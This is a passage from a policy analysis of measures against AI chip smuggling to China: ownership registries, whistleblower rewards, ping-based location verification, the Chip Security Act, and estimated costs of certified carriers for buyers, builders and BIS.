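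Together, the reports would form a registry showing who owns each chip. The registry would help investigators trace a chip found in the wrong place, though it couldn't detect an unreported sale. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they consider the data unreliable. If an investigator bought one of those chips, the registry would show the last company that reported owning it. The custody record alone would lead only to the first buyer, who might have sold the chip honestly.

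A registry might also make owners more careful. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and Grunewald and Fist say BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties on companies that didn't know about a violation. This gives a company a reason to avoid learning where its chips go. If it had to name its buyer and the delivery address, it would find it harder to claim later that it didn't know where they went.

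In the CSIS report, Harithas bases his privacy objection to registries on Intel's Pentium III. Privacy groups feared that software could read the processor's serial number over the internet and use it to track a person across websites. That objection is weak for chips in data centres, because a cloud server may work for thousands of customers in a week and its serial number identifies none of them. The registered owner is also nearly always a company.

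The objection would be much stronger if the registry included gaming cards in people's homes, or if it recorded who rented each chip and when. BIS could avoid both problems by limiting the registry to data centre chips and recording only their owner, operator and location. Companies would still have a legitimate interest in keeping their purchases secret from competitors, but BIS already has to protect that kind of information in licence applications.

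### Rewards for whistleblowers

Smuggling chips usually requires someone to repack the servers, cover the labels or write the false lease, and a reward might persuade one of those people to talk. Grunewald and Fist recommend a whistleblower reward programme modelled on the one run by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. The Commission's programme has helped collect between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties since 2011. Senators from both parties introduced a bill for a programme like the one proposed in April 2025. Grunewald and Fist would also let private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty, as the law already allows in cases of fraud against the government.

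Rewards can expose nearly any kind of diversion, including a false sale in which every document and delivery looks normal. They also work without a custody record, though serial numbers would help BIS confirm a tip. A tip led BIS to the New Jersey warehouse in Operation Gatekeeper, for example. But BIS can't predict when a tip will come, and it might come years after the chips have gone. The private lawsuits would do little against a shell company in Hong Kong with no assets an American court could reach.

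The CNAS report also recommends stricter customer checks by chip companies and their distributors, better sharing of intelligence with BIS, a larger BIS budget, and software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip isn't in China.

### Location verification by signal delay

The software would rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted computer called a landmark sends the chip an attestation request and measures how long the signed reply takes. If the reply arrives after *t* seconds and signals travel at speed *v*, the chip can be no further away than

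*d* = *v* × *t* / 2.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server delivered to Johor replies to a landmark (a computer at a known location) in Singapore within 4 milliseconds round trip, it is at most 400 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre, and about 17 even at the full speed of light. The 4-millisecond reply thus rules out Shenzhen, even though it doesn't show exactly where the server is. Measurements from several landmarks narrow the area further.

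The timing of a reply gives evidence of where the chip is, which attestation alone can't. A smuggler could have a computer in Johor pass the landmark's question on to a chip in Shenzhen, but the round trip would take too long, and the owner can't speed it up. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains that deliberately slowing the replies would widen the area where the chip could be, possibly to the whole world, which would look suspicious.

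Satellite positioning is more precise but less suitable, because people can fake the signals and data centre walls often block them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that adding delay-measuring software to chips is feasible and relatively cheap. According to AI Frontiers, fewer than 500 landmarks could cover the world with good accuracy, and the operator could rent them from cloud companies.

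The method depends on the chip's private key staying secret. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. A computer in Johor could then answer as if it were the chip, while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. They propose instead recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

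But a smuggler can stop a chip from responding just by unplugging it, and can then run it in China without ever contacting a landmark. The main sign of diversion would therefore be that a chip had stopped responding. Chips also stop responding when they break, lose their connection or are kept offline until a new building is ready. If 1 percent of 100,000 chips were offline at any time, BIS would have 1,000 unresponsive chips to explain. It would need a grace period of perhaps a week or two, and a way to ask the owner what had happened.

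Shipment tracking follows chips in transit, while location verification checks them after delivery. A tracker can follow a crate until its battery dies or someone removes it, but it doesn't identify the chips inside. A location-verification ping identifies the chip itself and can be repeated for years, but only when the chip has power and a connection. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older method in which employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and counted every sealed crate. That method was expensive and open to abuse, but it covered the part of the journey when a chip can't respond to a ping. Certified carriers would cover the same part.

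Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a processor in Singapore might run cloud services for an American company or train models for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location pings would look the same in both cases.

### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, an October 2026 report by CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares ways of checking a chip's location. It covers physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based verification. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four of the report's criteria. The other methods weren't secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard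 to verify.

The CSET researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections didn't find more per dollar than pings in any of them. This is strong evidence that pings are cheaper across the range of assumptions the researchers considered. But simulations can't show that the range was right, and nobody yet knows how smugglers would respond to a worldwide ping requirement.

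CSET recommends that BIS initially accept any method that meets the four criteria, and sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious results. Pings and inspections complement each other well because pings can cheaply identify the one data centre in a hundred where chips have stopped responding, and an inspector can then find out why.

Feldgoise also said that pings have serious limitations. The best accuracy CSET considers achievable is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Johor from Shenzhen, but not to show that a server is still in the approved data centre rather than in another company's building across town. Feldgoise expects location checks to produce leads for BIS and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks it impossible to know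 how much smuggling they would deter.

### NVIDIA's position

According to Caro, NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully". NVIDIA has also campaigned against adding controls to its chips, under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

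NVIDIA seems to have been less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois congressman who cosponsored the act, said the company's representatives reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put it in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to a request for confirmation.

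NVIDIA's actions support Foster's account. By the end of November 2026, it had announced location verification for specialist cloud companies outside the United States, though without a start date. Voltgrid News reports that NVIDIA's tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers 100,000 chips. That is less than a tenth of the leading-edge chips NVIDIA shipped in 2023 alone, but it makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. NVIDIA could still reasonably object to the cost, the security risks or the effect on foreign customers.

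### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act*, as introduced in May 2025, would have required location verification on controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. *UNANIMOUS*, an announcement from Bill Huizenga's office, reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026. Congress as a whole had not approved the act.

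In June, Huizenga offered a later version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Every exported AI chip would need a safeguard that can reliably show whether anyone has illegally sent it to China or another destination of concern. Commerce could accept pings, audits or, for chips that a US-based company continuously controls, periodic attestations. It could also set different requirements for different regions and companies.

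| Deadline | Step in the June 2026 text |
|---|---|
| 210 days after enactment | Commerce reports to Congress on which mechanisms it will propose |
| 270 days after enactment | Commerce publishes draft regulations |
| 1 year after enactment | Commerce issues the final rule and the requirement begins |
| 2 years after enactment | Commerce assesses whether stronger mechanisms are needed |
| Up to 2 years after that assessment | Commerce may require the stronger mechanisms |

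If the act became law in December 2026, the first requirement might not take effect until December 2027, and any stronger one not until about December 2030. Rehman considers these deadlines far too long and urges Commerce to act well before them. The text also became weaker between March and June. Under the committee's version, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted, but under the June version it "may include" one. Without that duty, a company could notice that 500 chips had stopped responding and not report it.

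The June text would also let Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user. Rehman thinks the record should be compulsory. To maintain it, Commerce could demand information from anyone involved in a chip's sale, distribution, physical security or export. This would probably include many carriers and warehouses, so BIS could collect much of the custody record without certifying anyone. But the act wouldn't apply to chips inside the United States, so it wouldn't have covered the chips in Operation Gatekeeper's New York-area warehouses until they were exported.

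The June text of the Chip Security Act says that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, such as a kill switch, or meaningfully undermines its cybersecurity. It also preserves Commerce's other existing enforcement powers. Opponents are wrong that the act requires a kill switch, but supporters overstate how firmly it rules one out. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, for example, maintains that the bill explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors.

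Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing protested in July against the plan to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the defence bill. The negotiated text of the defence bill, released on December 8, requires businesses to track their chips, according to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg story, attributes this requirement to the Chip Security Act and says Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The House had not yet voted when these reports appeared, so the act was not law. Negotiators may also have changed its details since June.

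### Which measures could replace certified carriers

| Measure | What it detects | How soon | What it needs from the custody record |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use check | Missing servers and dummies | At the next visit | Serial numbers and the delivery address |
| Resale reports | Later owners, if sellers are honest | Within about a month | Serial numbers and the first owner |
| Registry | The last declared owner of a chip found elsewhere | When someone finds the chip | Serial numbers and the first owner |
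| Whistleblower rewards | Any scheme that an insider reveals | Unpredictable | Nothing, though serial numbers help confirm a tip |
| Pings | Chips that go silent or answer from too far away | Days or weeks after they stop answering | Serial numbers, the approved site and the expected installation date |

Location verification comes closest to replacing certified carriers. BIS could require every chip to respond to a location check from near its approved site within, say, 60 days of leaving the factory. This would expose thefts in transit as well as front companies that sent their chips straight to China. In the hypothetical theft at Kuala Lumpur airport, BIS would learn by day 60 that 32 chips had not responded. Certification would mainly add speed and a clearer idea of whom to question, since a certified carrier would have reported the chips missing by day 6 and shown who had them last.

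End-use checks and a registry need the factory's serial numbers, but they don't need certified carriers. A server builder could send BIS the list directly and then ship the goods with any company. This would be a sensible first step even if BIS never certified any carriers, because inspectors can't identify missing chips without a list of the ones that should be there.

Certified carriers would help most with resale reports, which otherwise rely on the honesty of companies that may be smuggling. If the rules also covered moves after the first delivery, a carrier that collected fifty servers from a Malaysian data centre would create an independent record of their departure. BIS could compare that record with the owner's reports and question the owner if no sale had been reported. The owner could avoid creating the record by hiring an uncertified trucking company, but the chips would then stop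 responding to pings, and BIS would know which data centre to visit.

Pings may not work securely on older chips such as the A100, so for those BIS would have to rely more on serial numbers, inspections and the people who transport the chips.

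## What the scheme would cost and who would pay

Nobody seems to have published a cost estimate for the full scheme. CSIS calls its recommendations "entirely modest", but it bases this on workshops, regional units with two to four BIS staff, and analytics software. That list leaves out the waybill system, the carriers' own costs and any delay to shipments.

Certified transport would add well under 1 percent to the price of a large order, by a rough estimate. Delays could easily cost more than the fees. The fixed costs would be hardest on small forwarders and small buyers.

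### The bill for one consignment

The 64 servers in the hypothetical shipment to Malaysia are worth $19.2 million, at $300,000 each. If the certified carriers charged $5,000 in total to scan the crates, check the seals and keep the record, their fee would be about 0.03 percent of the shipment's value.

The buyer also has money tied up in the servers while they travel. If *F* is the fee, *V* the value of the goods, *r* the annual cost of financing and *d* the number of days' delay, the extra cost is

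*C* = *F* + *V* × *r* × *d* / 365.

At 10 percent a year, each day of delay costs about $5,300, and a week costs about $37,000. The fee is therefore less than the cost of one day's delay.

| Assumptions | Fee | Cost of delay | Total | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | $5,000 | $0 | $5,000 | 0.03% |
| One day at 10% | $5,000 | $5,300 | $10,300 | 0.05% |
| One week at 5% | $5,000 | $18,400 | $23,400 | 0.12% |
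| One week at 10% | $5,000 | $36,800 | $41,800 | 0.22% |
| One week at 10%, servers at $400,000 | $5,000 | $49,100 | $54,100 | 0.21% |
| One day at 10%, ten times the fee | $50,000 | $5,300 | $55,300 | 0.29% |

The price of $400,000 a server comes from an order that Grunewald and Fist describe, in which a smuggler handled servers containing 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. At eight chips each, that is 300 servers. The price may include a premium for the smuggler's risk, since an order in the Californian case works out at about $280,000 a server.

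Financing costs alone may also understate the cost of delay. If a cloud company could rent out each chip for $2 an hour, a week's delay to 512 chips would lose it up to about $172,000 in rent, assuming that customers would have rented every chip all week and ignoring the cost of electricity. A data centre still waiting for its power connection would lose no rent.

A flat fee would be harder on small buyers. For an order of one server, $5,000 is 1.7 percent of the price. A fee of about $78 per server would avoid this and still raise $5,000 from the 64-server order.

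Scanning crates shouldn't take long, so most of the delay would probably come from holds, for example when a shipment's waybill doesn't match its export declaration. BIS could limit the delay by promising to resolve each mismatch within a day or two, but it would need staff on duty during Asian business hours to keep that promise.

### What logistics providers would pay

A carrier would pay for its application, staff checks, training, record-keeping and audits. Programmes that certify logistics companies for other purposes give some idea of the amounts.

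C-TPAT, the US customs partnership, has the best-documented costs. For the *Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism Cost/Benefit Survey* (Diop and Hartman, 2007), the University of Virginia invited about 6,000 members to take part, and 1,756 did. The largest set-up cost was physical security, such as fences and cameras, averaging $38,471. The largest running costs were security guards, at $40,441, and the salaries and expenses of other staff, at $28,454.

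FreightWaves' *Many companies claim C-TPAT security program generates ROI* lists nine set-up costs with a percentage beside each. If each percentage is the share of members that incurred that cost, the average member spent about $83,000 to join, and a company that incurred all nine spent about $215,000. Prices have risen a lot since the 2007 survey, but half the members surveyed already met most or nearly all of the criteria before they applied, and many carriers of AI servers would too.

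TSA's *Air Cargo Screening* (2011), the final rule for the air-cargo screening programme, put the certified facilities' costs at about $1.2 billion over ten years. Screening staff accounted for 54 percent of this, equipment for 26 percent and chain-of-custody measures for only 2 percent. The low share for custody is encouraging for a scheme that is mainly about custody. The breakdown also suggests that BIS should drop or at least relax Harithas's criterion on screening technology, since scanners are expensive and would do little to detect diversion.

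Background checks and written procedures would be fairly cheap. In 2022, the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed national licensing standards for drug wholesalers and logistics providers. It estimated the cost of each task by multiplying the hours required by the workers' wages. According to FDA's *National Standards for the Licensure of Wholesale Drug Distributors*, a background check would cost about $129, and an average logistics facility would need 58 hours to write its procedures. At that price, a carrier could check 100 employees for $12,900.

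FDA expected the rule to cost $16.9 million a year, or about $7,000 for each of the 2,410 facilities if spread evenly. It estimated the benefits at $10.7 million, with a range of $1.3 million to $31.5 million, so they might or might not exceed the cost. BIS would have at least as much trouble valuing the diversion it prevented.

Carriers would pass most of these costs on. A $5,000 fee looks high compared with the cost of air-cargo screening. Dividing TSA's first-year cost estimate by the weight of cargo that passenger aircraft carried gives about 6 cents a pound. At that rate, screening 64 servers weighing 300 pounds each would cost about $1,200. But certified carriers would handle far fewer shipments, so each shipment would have to cover a larger share of the fixed costs.

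### What server builders would pay

Builders would have to link their factory records to the waybill system, enter the serial numbers and classification, and check that the buyer had chosen a certified carrier. Most of the cost would be for software, since the chips already have serial numbers. Builders would also have fewer carriers to choose from.

The United States already requires similar tracking for medicines. Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, companies must trace prescription drugs electronically by package from manufacturers to wholesalers and pharmacies. Chien, de Jesus and colleagues tested a blockchain tracking system at a busy American pharmacy and projected a compliance cost of 17 cents a unit, though they warned that it could be much higher. Tracing the 512 chips in the Malaysian shipment would cost $87 at that rate.

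Installing a system costs much more. Packaging World's *Track-and-trace mandate could be costly* reports an early estimate by pharmacy trade groups of $84,000 to $110,000 per store in the first year. The groups had an interest in a high figure, but the contrast with 17 cents is plausible because a pharmacy has to buy equipment and train staff before it can trace its first package. A builder that ships hundreds of consignments a year could spread such costs across them, but a small reseller could not.

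The medicine law also took much longer to implement than Congress intended. The FDA was due to begin enforcing the package-level requirements in November 2023 but postponed enforcement after hearing from pharmacy organisations, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement*. In October 2024 it gave companies more time, partly to avoid shortages. Regulatory Focus reports that manufacturers had until May 2025, with later deadlines for wholesalers and larger pharmacies.

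Pharmacy companies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians are still exempt. On August 6, 2026, FDA extended their exemption by another year to finish studying how the law affects them, according to ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief*. FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act* gives the new end date as November 27, 2027, fourteen years after Congress passed the law. FDA also proposed the licensing standards for logistics providers six years late, according to Regulatory Focus' *FDA issues long-awaited licensing rules for drug distributors and 3PLs*.

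AI servers should be easier to trace, because far fewer companies handle them and each item is worth much more. But here too, a company couldn't use the record until the companies before and after it in the chain could read and write the same format. BIS also couldn't safely copy FDA's exemption for small companies, because smugglers could then ship through an exempt company. BIS would do better to offer a simple web form that small forwarders could use without buying new software.

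### BIS's budget and staff

BIS would have to certify the carriers, audit them and follow up on their reports. Its total budget for fiscal year 2026 is $235 million, according to *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave Congress the enforcement figures in July, and he also asked for a large increase in *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026).

| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
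|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials stationed overseas | 25 | 65 |

The administration has requested $450 million and 1,077 positions for BIS as a whole, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. Congress decides what BIS will get.

If BIS certified 50 carriers and spent 40 working days a year on each, including visits to several sites and checks of actual shipments, the work would take 2,000 days, or about nine full-time employees. BIS would need nearly three more employees to investigate reports if the carriers handled 2,000 consignments a year, a tenth of those consignments led to a report, and each report took three days. Enforcement costs BIS about $410,000 per position, so the 12 employees would cost around $5 million a year.

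That is only 4 percent of the enforcement budget, but BIS would have to hire the staff or reassign them. Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials already have more cases and leads than they can handle. Reassignment would take 12 people away from work such as investigating Supermicro's alleged false buyer, which a custody record would probably not have caught.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argues that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the argument works better for investigators than for carrier auditors, whose success would mean fewer violations to fine. A few large settlements can also account for most of a year's penalties. BIS's settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, was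 for $252 million.

BIS's funded positions grew from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, but GAO, the federal auditor, found that the agency had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its needs year by year. Carriers that invested in certification would risk BIS not having enough staff to process their renewals.

BIS could use private auditors to reduce the number of staff it needs. TSA planned to do this for cargo screening, but several commenters objected that auditors paid by the companies they inspect would have a conflict of interest. TSA dropped the plan, mainly because it had expected 15,000 applications and had certified only a little over 1,000 facilities. It estimated that dropping private auditors saved $65.9 million over ten years, discounted at 7 percent. BIS would probably have few enough applicants to do without them in the United States too. If it needed private auditors in Asia,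 carriers could pay BIS, which would then choose and pay the auditor.

### A rough total

The table adds up the scheme's costs for 2,000 consignments a year, each worth $19.2 million. Together the consignments would be worth $38.4 billion, roughly a fifth of NVIDIA's annual sales outside the hyperscalers at the rate it reported for October 2026. The costs include an assumed $1,000 per consignment that builders spend on software and records. BIS's share includes $1.4 million a year for a database, which is what TSA expected to spend on its cargo data system.

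| Payer | Cost | If the average delay is one day | If the average delay is one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | Custody fees, which cover the carriers' costs | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| Buyers | Financing during delays | $10.5 million | $73.6 million |
| Server builders | Software and serial-number records | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| BIS | Staff and database | $6.3 million | $6.3 million |
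| Total | | $28.8 million | $91.9 million |

The total is about 0.08 percent of the goods' value in the first case and 0.24 percent in the second. The 50 carriers would receive an average of $200,000 a year from the fees, which looks like enough to cover certification. Builders would probably also pass their own costs on to buyers.

Whether this is good value depends on how much smuggling it would stop. If the scheme stopped 1 percent of the 280,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took into China in 2025, the lower total would be about $10,000 for each one. If it stopped 0.1 percent, the cost would be about $103,000 each, well over the price of a new H100. The known cases suggest that the share would be small unless the scheme also covered the chips' later moves.

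These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more, as official forecasts for similar programmes have been. When TSA issued its first cargo screening rule in 2009, it expected the rule to cost $2.8 billion over ten years, including $384 million for the agency itself, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, Transportation Security Administration* (2009). Two years later, TSA had lowered the total to $1.8 billion and its own share to $73 million.

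TSA based its preferred estimate on the fees that companies charged in a similar British programme. When it instead added up each participant's costs, it got $2.3 billion. The forecasts fell largely because freight forwarders did much of the screening that TSA had expected many shippers to do themselves, so fewer companies needed certification. The cost of delay, however, rose from $297 million to $377 million after TSA updated its assumptions and corrected errors in its model. Delay made up about a fifth of the final total, and it is probably the cost that BIS would find hardest to predict.

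### Faster customs, cheaper insurance and a share of the fees

Harithas proposes three incentives to make the scheme more attractive. Faster customs treatment would be the most valuable, if carriers got it. Saving one day on the 64-server shipment would be worth about $5,300, slightly more than the assumed fee.

C-TPAT promises a similar benefit, but members have reported mixed results. In the 2007 survey, 35 percent of importers said joining had reduced their inspections, by about half on average. Among highway carriers, 42 percent reported shorter waits at the border and 44 percent reported no change. BIS can't grant faster treatment in Malaysia or Singapore, so carriers there would get it only if the local customs service agreed.

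Members have become more positive about C-TPAT over time. In 2007, 33 percent said the benefits outweighed the costs, 24 percent said they were about equal, and 26 percent said it was too early to judge. *Balancing Supply Chain Security and Economic Efficiency* (2022) reports that in a 2010 survey, which nearly half of all members answered, 30 percent of companies in their first year saw a net benefit, compared with 48 percent of those certified for more than five years. In a later University of Houston study, which a third of the 11,000 members answered, about half of respondents saw a net benefit, according to CT Strategies' *A Holistic Assessment of CBP’s CTPAT Program*.

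These are opinions rather than audited accounts, and dissatisfied companies may have left or ignored the surveys. More than half the companies in the Houston study also reported at least moderate costs for things such as physical security and dedicated staff, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CTPAT Members See Benefits but Seek Improvements, Study Finds*. MIQ (2014), a logistics company, quotes a 2011 customs survey that found savings offset the costs "in only a minority of cases".

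Most companies seem to join for commercial reasons. In 2007, 62 percent of members that weren't importers said they joined mainly because their business partners required it. If BIS made certified transport a licence condition, server builders and buyers would put the same pressure on carriers, whether or not customs officers treated them better.

Lower insurance premiums are less promising. Harithas reasons that insurers might charge less because shipments with a digital waybill are easier to track. If the buyer pays 0.1 percent of the value, or $19,200, to insure the 64 servers, the insurer would have to cut the premium by 26 percent to cover a $5,000 fee. It might do so if thefts fell, but it would need several years of claims to know. A cargo insurer also has little reason to care about a buyer who receives the servers and then sends them to China. In the 2007 survey, C-TPAT members rated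 cheaper insurance the least important of the potential benefits.

The remaining incentive would give distributors and resellers a share of the waybill fee, which Harithas says would turn compliance into a source of revenue. This creates a conflict of interest, because a seller would earn money for each waybill it issued and nothing for turning away a suspicious buyer. A seller could also earn more by splitting one order into many waybills, which would make the record harder to follow.

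The payment would probably be too small to change much, though. A 5 percent share of a $5,000 fee is $250, while a reseller with a 5 percent margin would earn $960,000 from selling the servers. That margin gives the seller a far stronger reason to overlook a front company. A share large enough to influence sellers would make the conflict worse, and a small one would have little purpose because the waybill is compulsory. If BIS wants to reward sellers, it could give faster licence decisions to those whose records pass an audit, or pay for reports that lead to a seizure.

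### Industry's objections

Chipmakers could lose sales if foreign buyers disliked the records or the delays. A price increase of 0.1 or 0.2 percent is unlikely to send many buyers to a competitor, but unpredictable delays or the fear that American officials would see their purchasing plans might. Losing even one $19.2 million order in a thousand would cost sellers an average of $19,200 in revenue per consignment, nearly four times the custody fee. But a seller with a waiting list could sell the same servers to another buyer, and some of the lost orders would be from the smugglers the scheme is meant to stop.

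Small forwarders have a stronger complaint. Some commenters told TSA that its screening programme would put small and medium-sized forwarders out of business. FDA estimated that its licensing rule would cost small logistics firms more than 1 percent of their annual revenue. Chip certification could be worse for a company that rarely handles servers. If joining cost $83,000, a forwarder with five consignments in its first year would have to recover $16,600 from each, while one with 500 would have to recover $166.

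TSA replied that its programme was voluntary, that companies could search cargo by hand instead of buying scanners, and that they could pay a certified company to do the screening. The last option would also work for chips, since a small forwarder could keep its customer and hire a certified carrier for the controlled shipment, though it would lose part of its income. It wouldn't need a certificate for any other cargo. BIS could also charge small applicants less or help them with software. TSA reimbursed some companies for part of the cost of their screening equipment, but the money ran out.

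If few small forwarders applied, a handful of large ones might win most of the trade and raise their prices. If flying the 64 servers to Malaysia cost $60,000, a 20 percent increase would add $12,000, more than twice the custody fee. BIS would also find it harder to suspend a carrier that moved a third of all AI servers.

However, some concentration would lower costs. TSA's programme cost less than expected partly because one forwarder could screen cargo for many shippers. The forwarding business was also concentrated long before AI chips, as McGlinchey's figures for ocean shipping show. BIS could accept applications all year and aim for at least three or four independent carriers on each major route. It should delay the requirement on routes that don't have enough carriers.

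Companies also object to proving the same thing to several agencies. A trade association told TSA that many of its members already had to meet security rules under C-TPAT, defence contracts and export regulations, and asked the agencies to recognise one another's programmes. TSA replied that it had drawn on C-TPAT and TAPA where it could, but its own programme had extra requirements for staff and sites.

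For chips, the scheme overlaps mainly with licensing. A licence application deals with whether a particular buyer should have the chips, and a custody record gives evidence that the chips reached that buyer, so one can't replace the other. But both need the same product classification, quantities, addresses and names. BIS should let companies enter these details once and copy them into the licence, the export declaration and the waybill. That would save time and make it easier to notice when someone had changed an entry.

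BIS could also combine its renewals with the TSA's. FreightWaves' *TSA rule change provides regulatory relief to air logistics providers* reports that the Airforwarders Association supports moving one TSA programme from annual renewal to renewal every three years, to match the cargo screening certificate. The pilots' union opposed the change, arguing that high staff turnover made yearly checks of training necessary. BIS could satisfy both groups by renewing certificates every three years, on the same date as the TSA approval, while keeping the annual updates on owners and staff.
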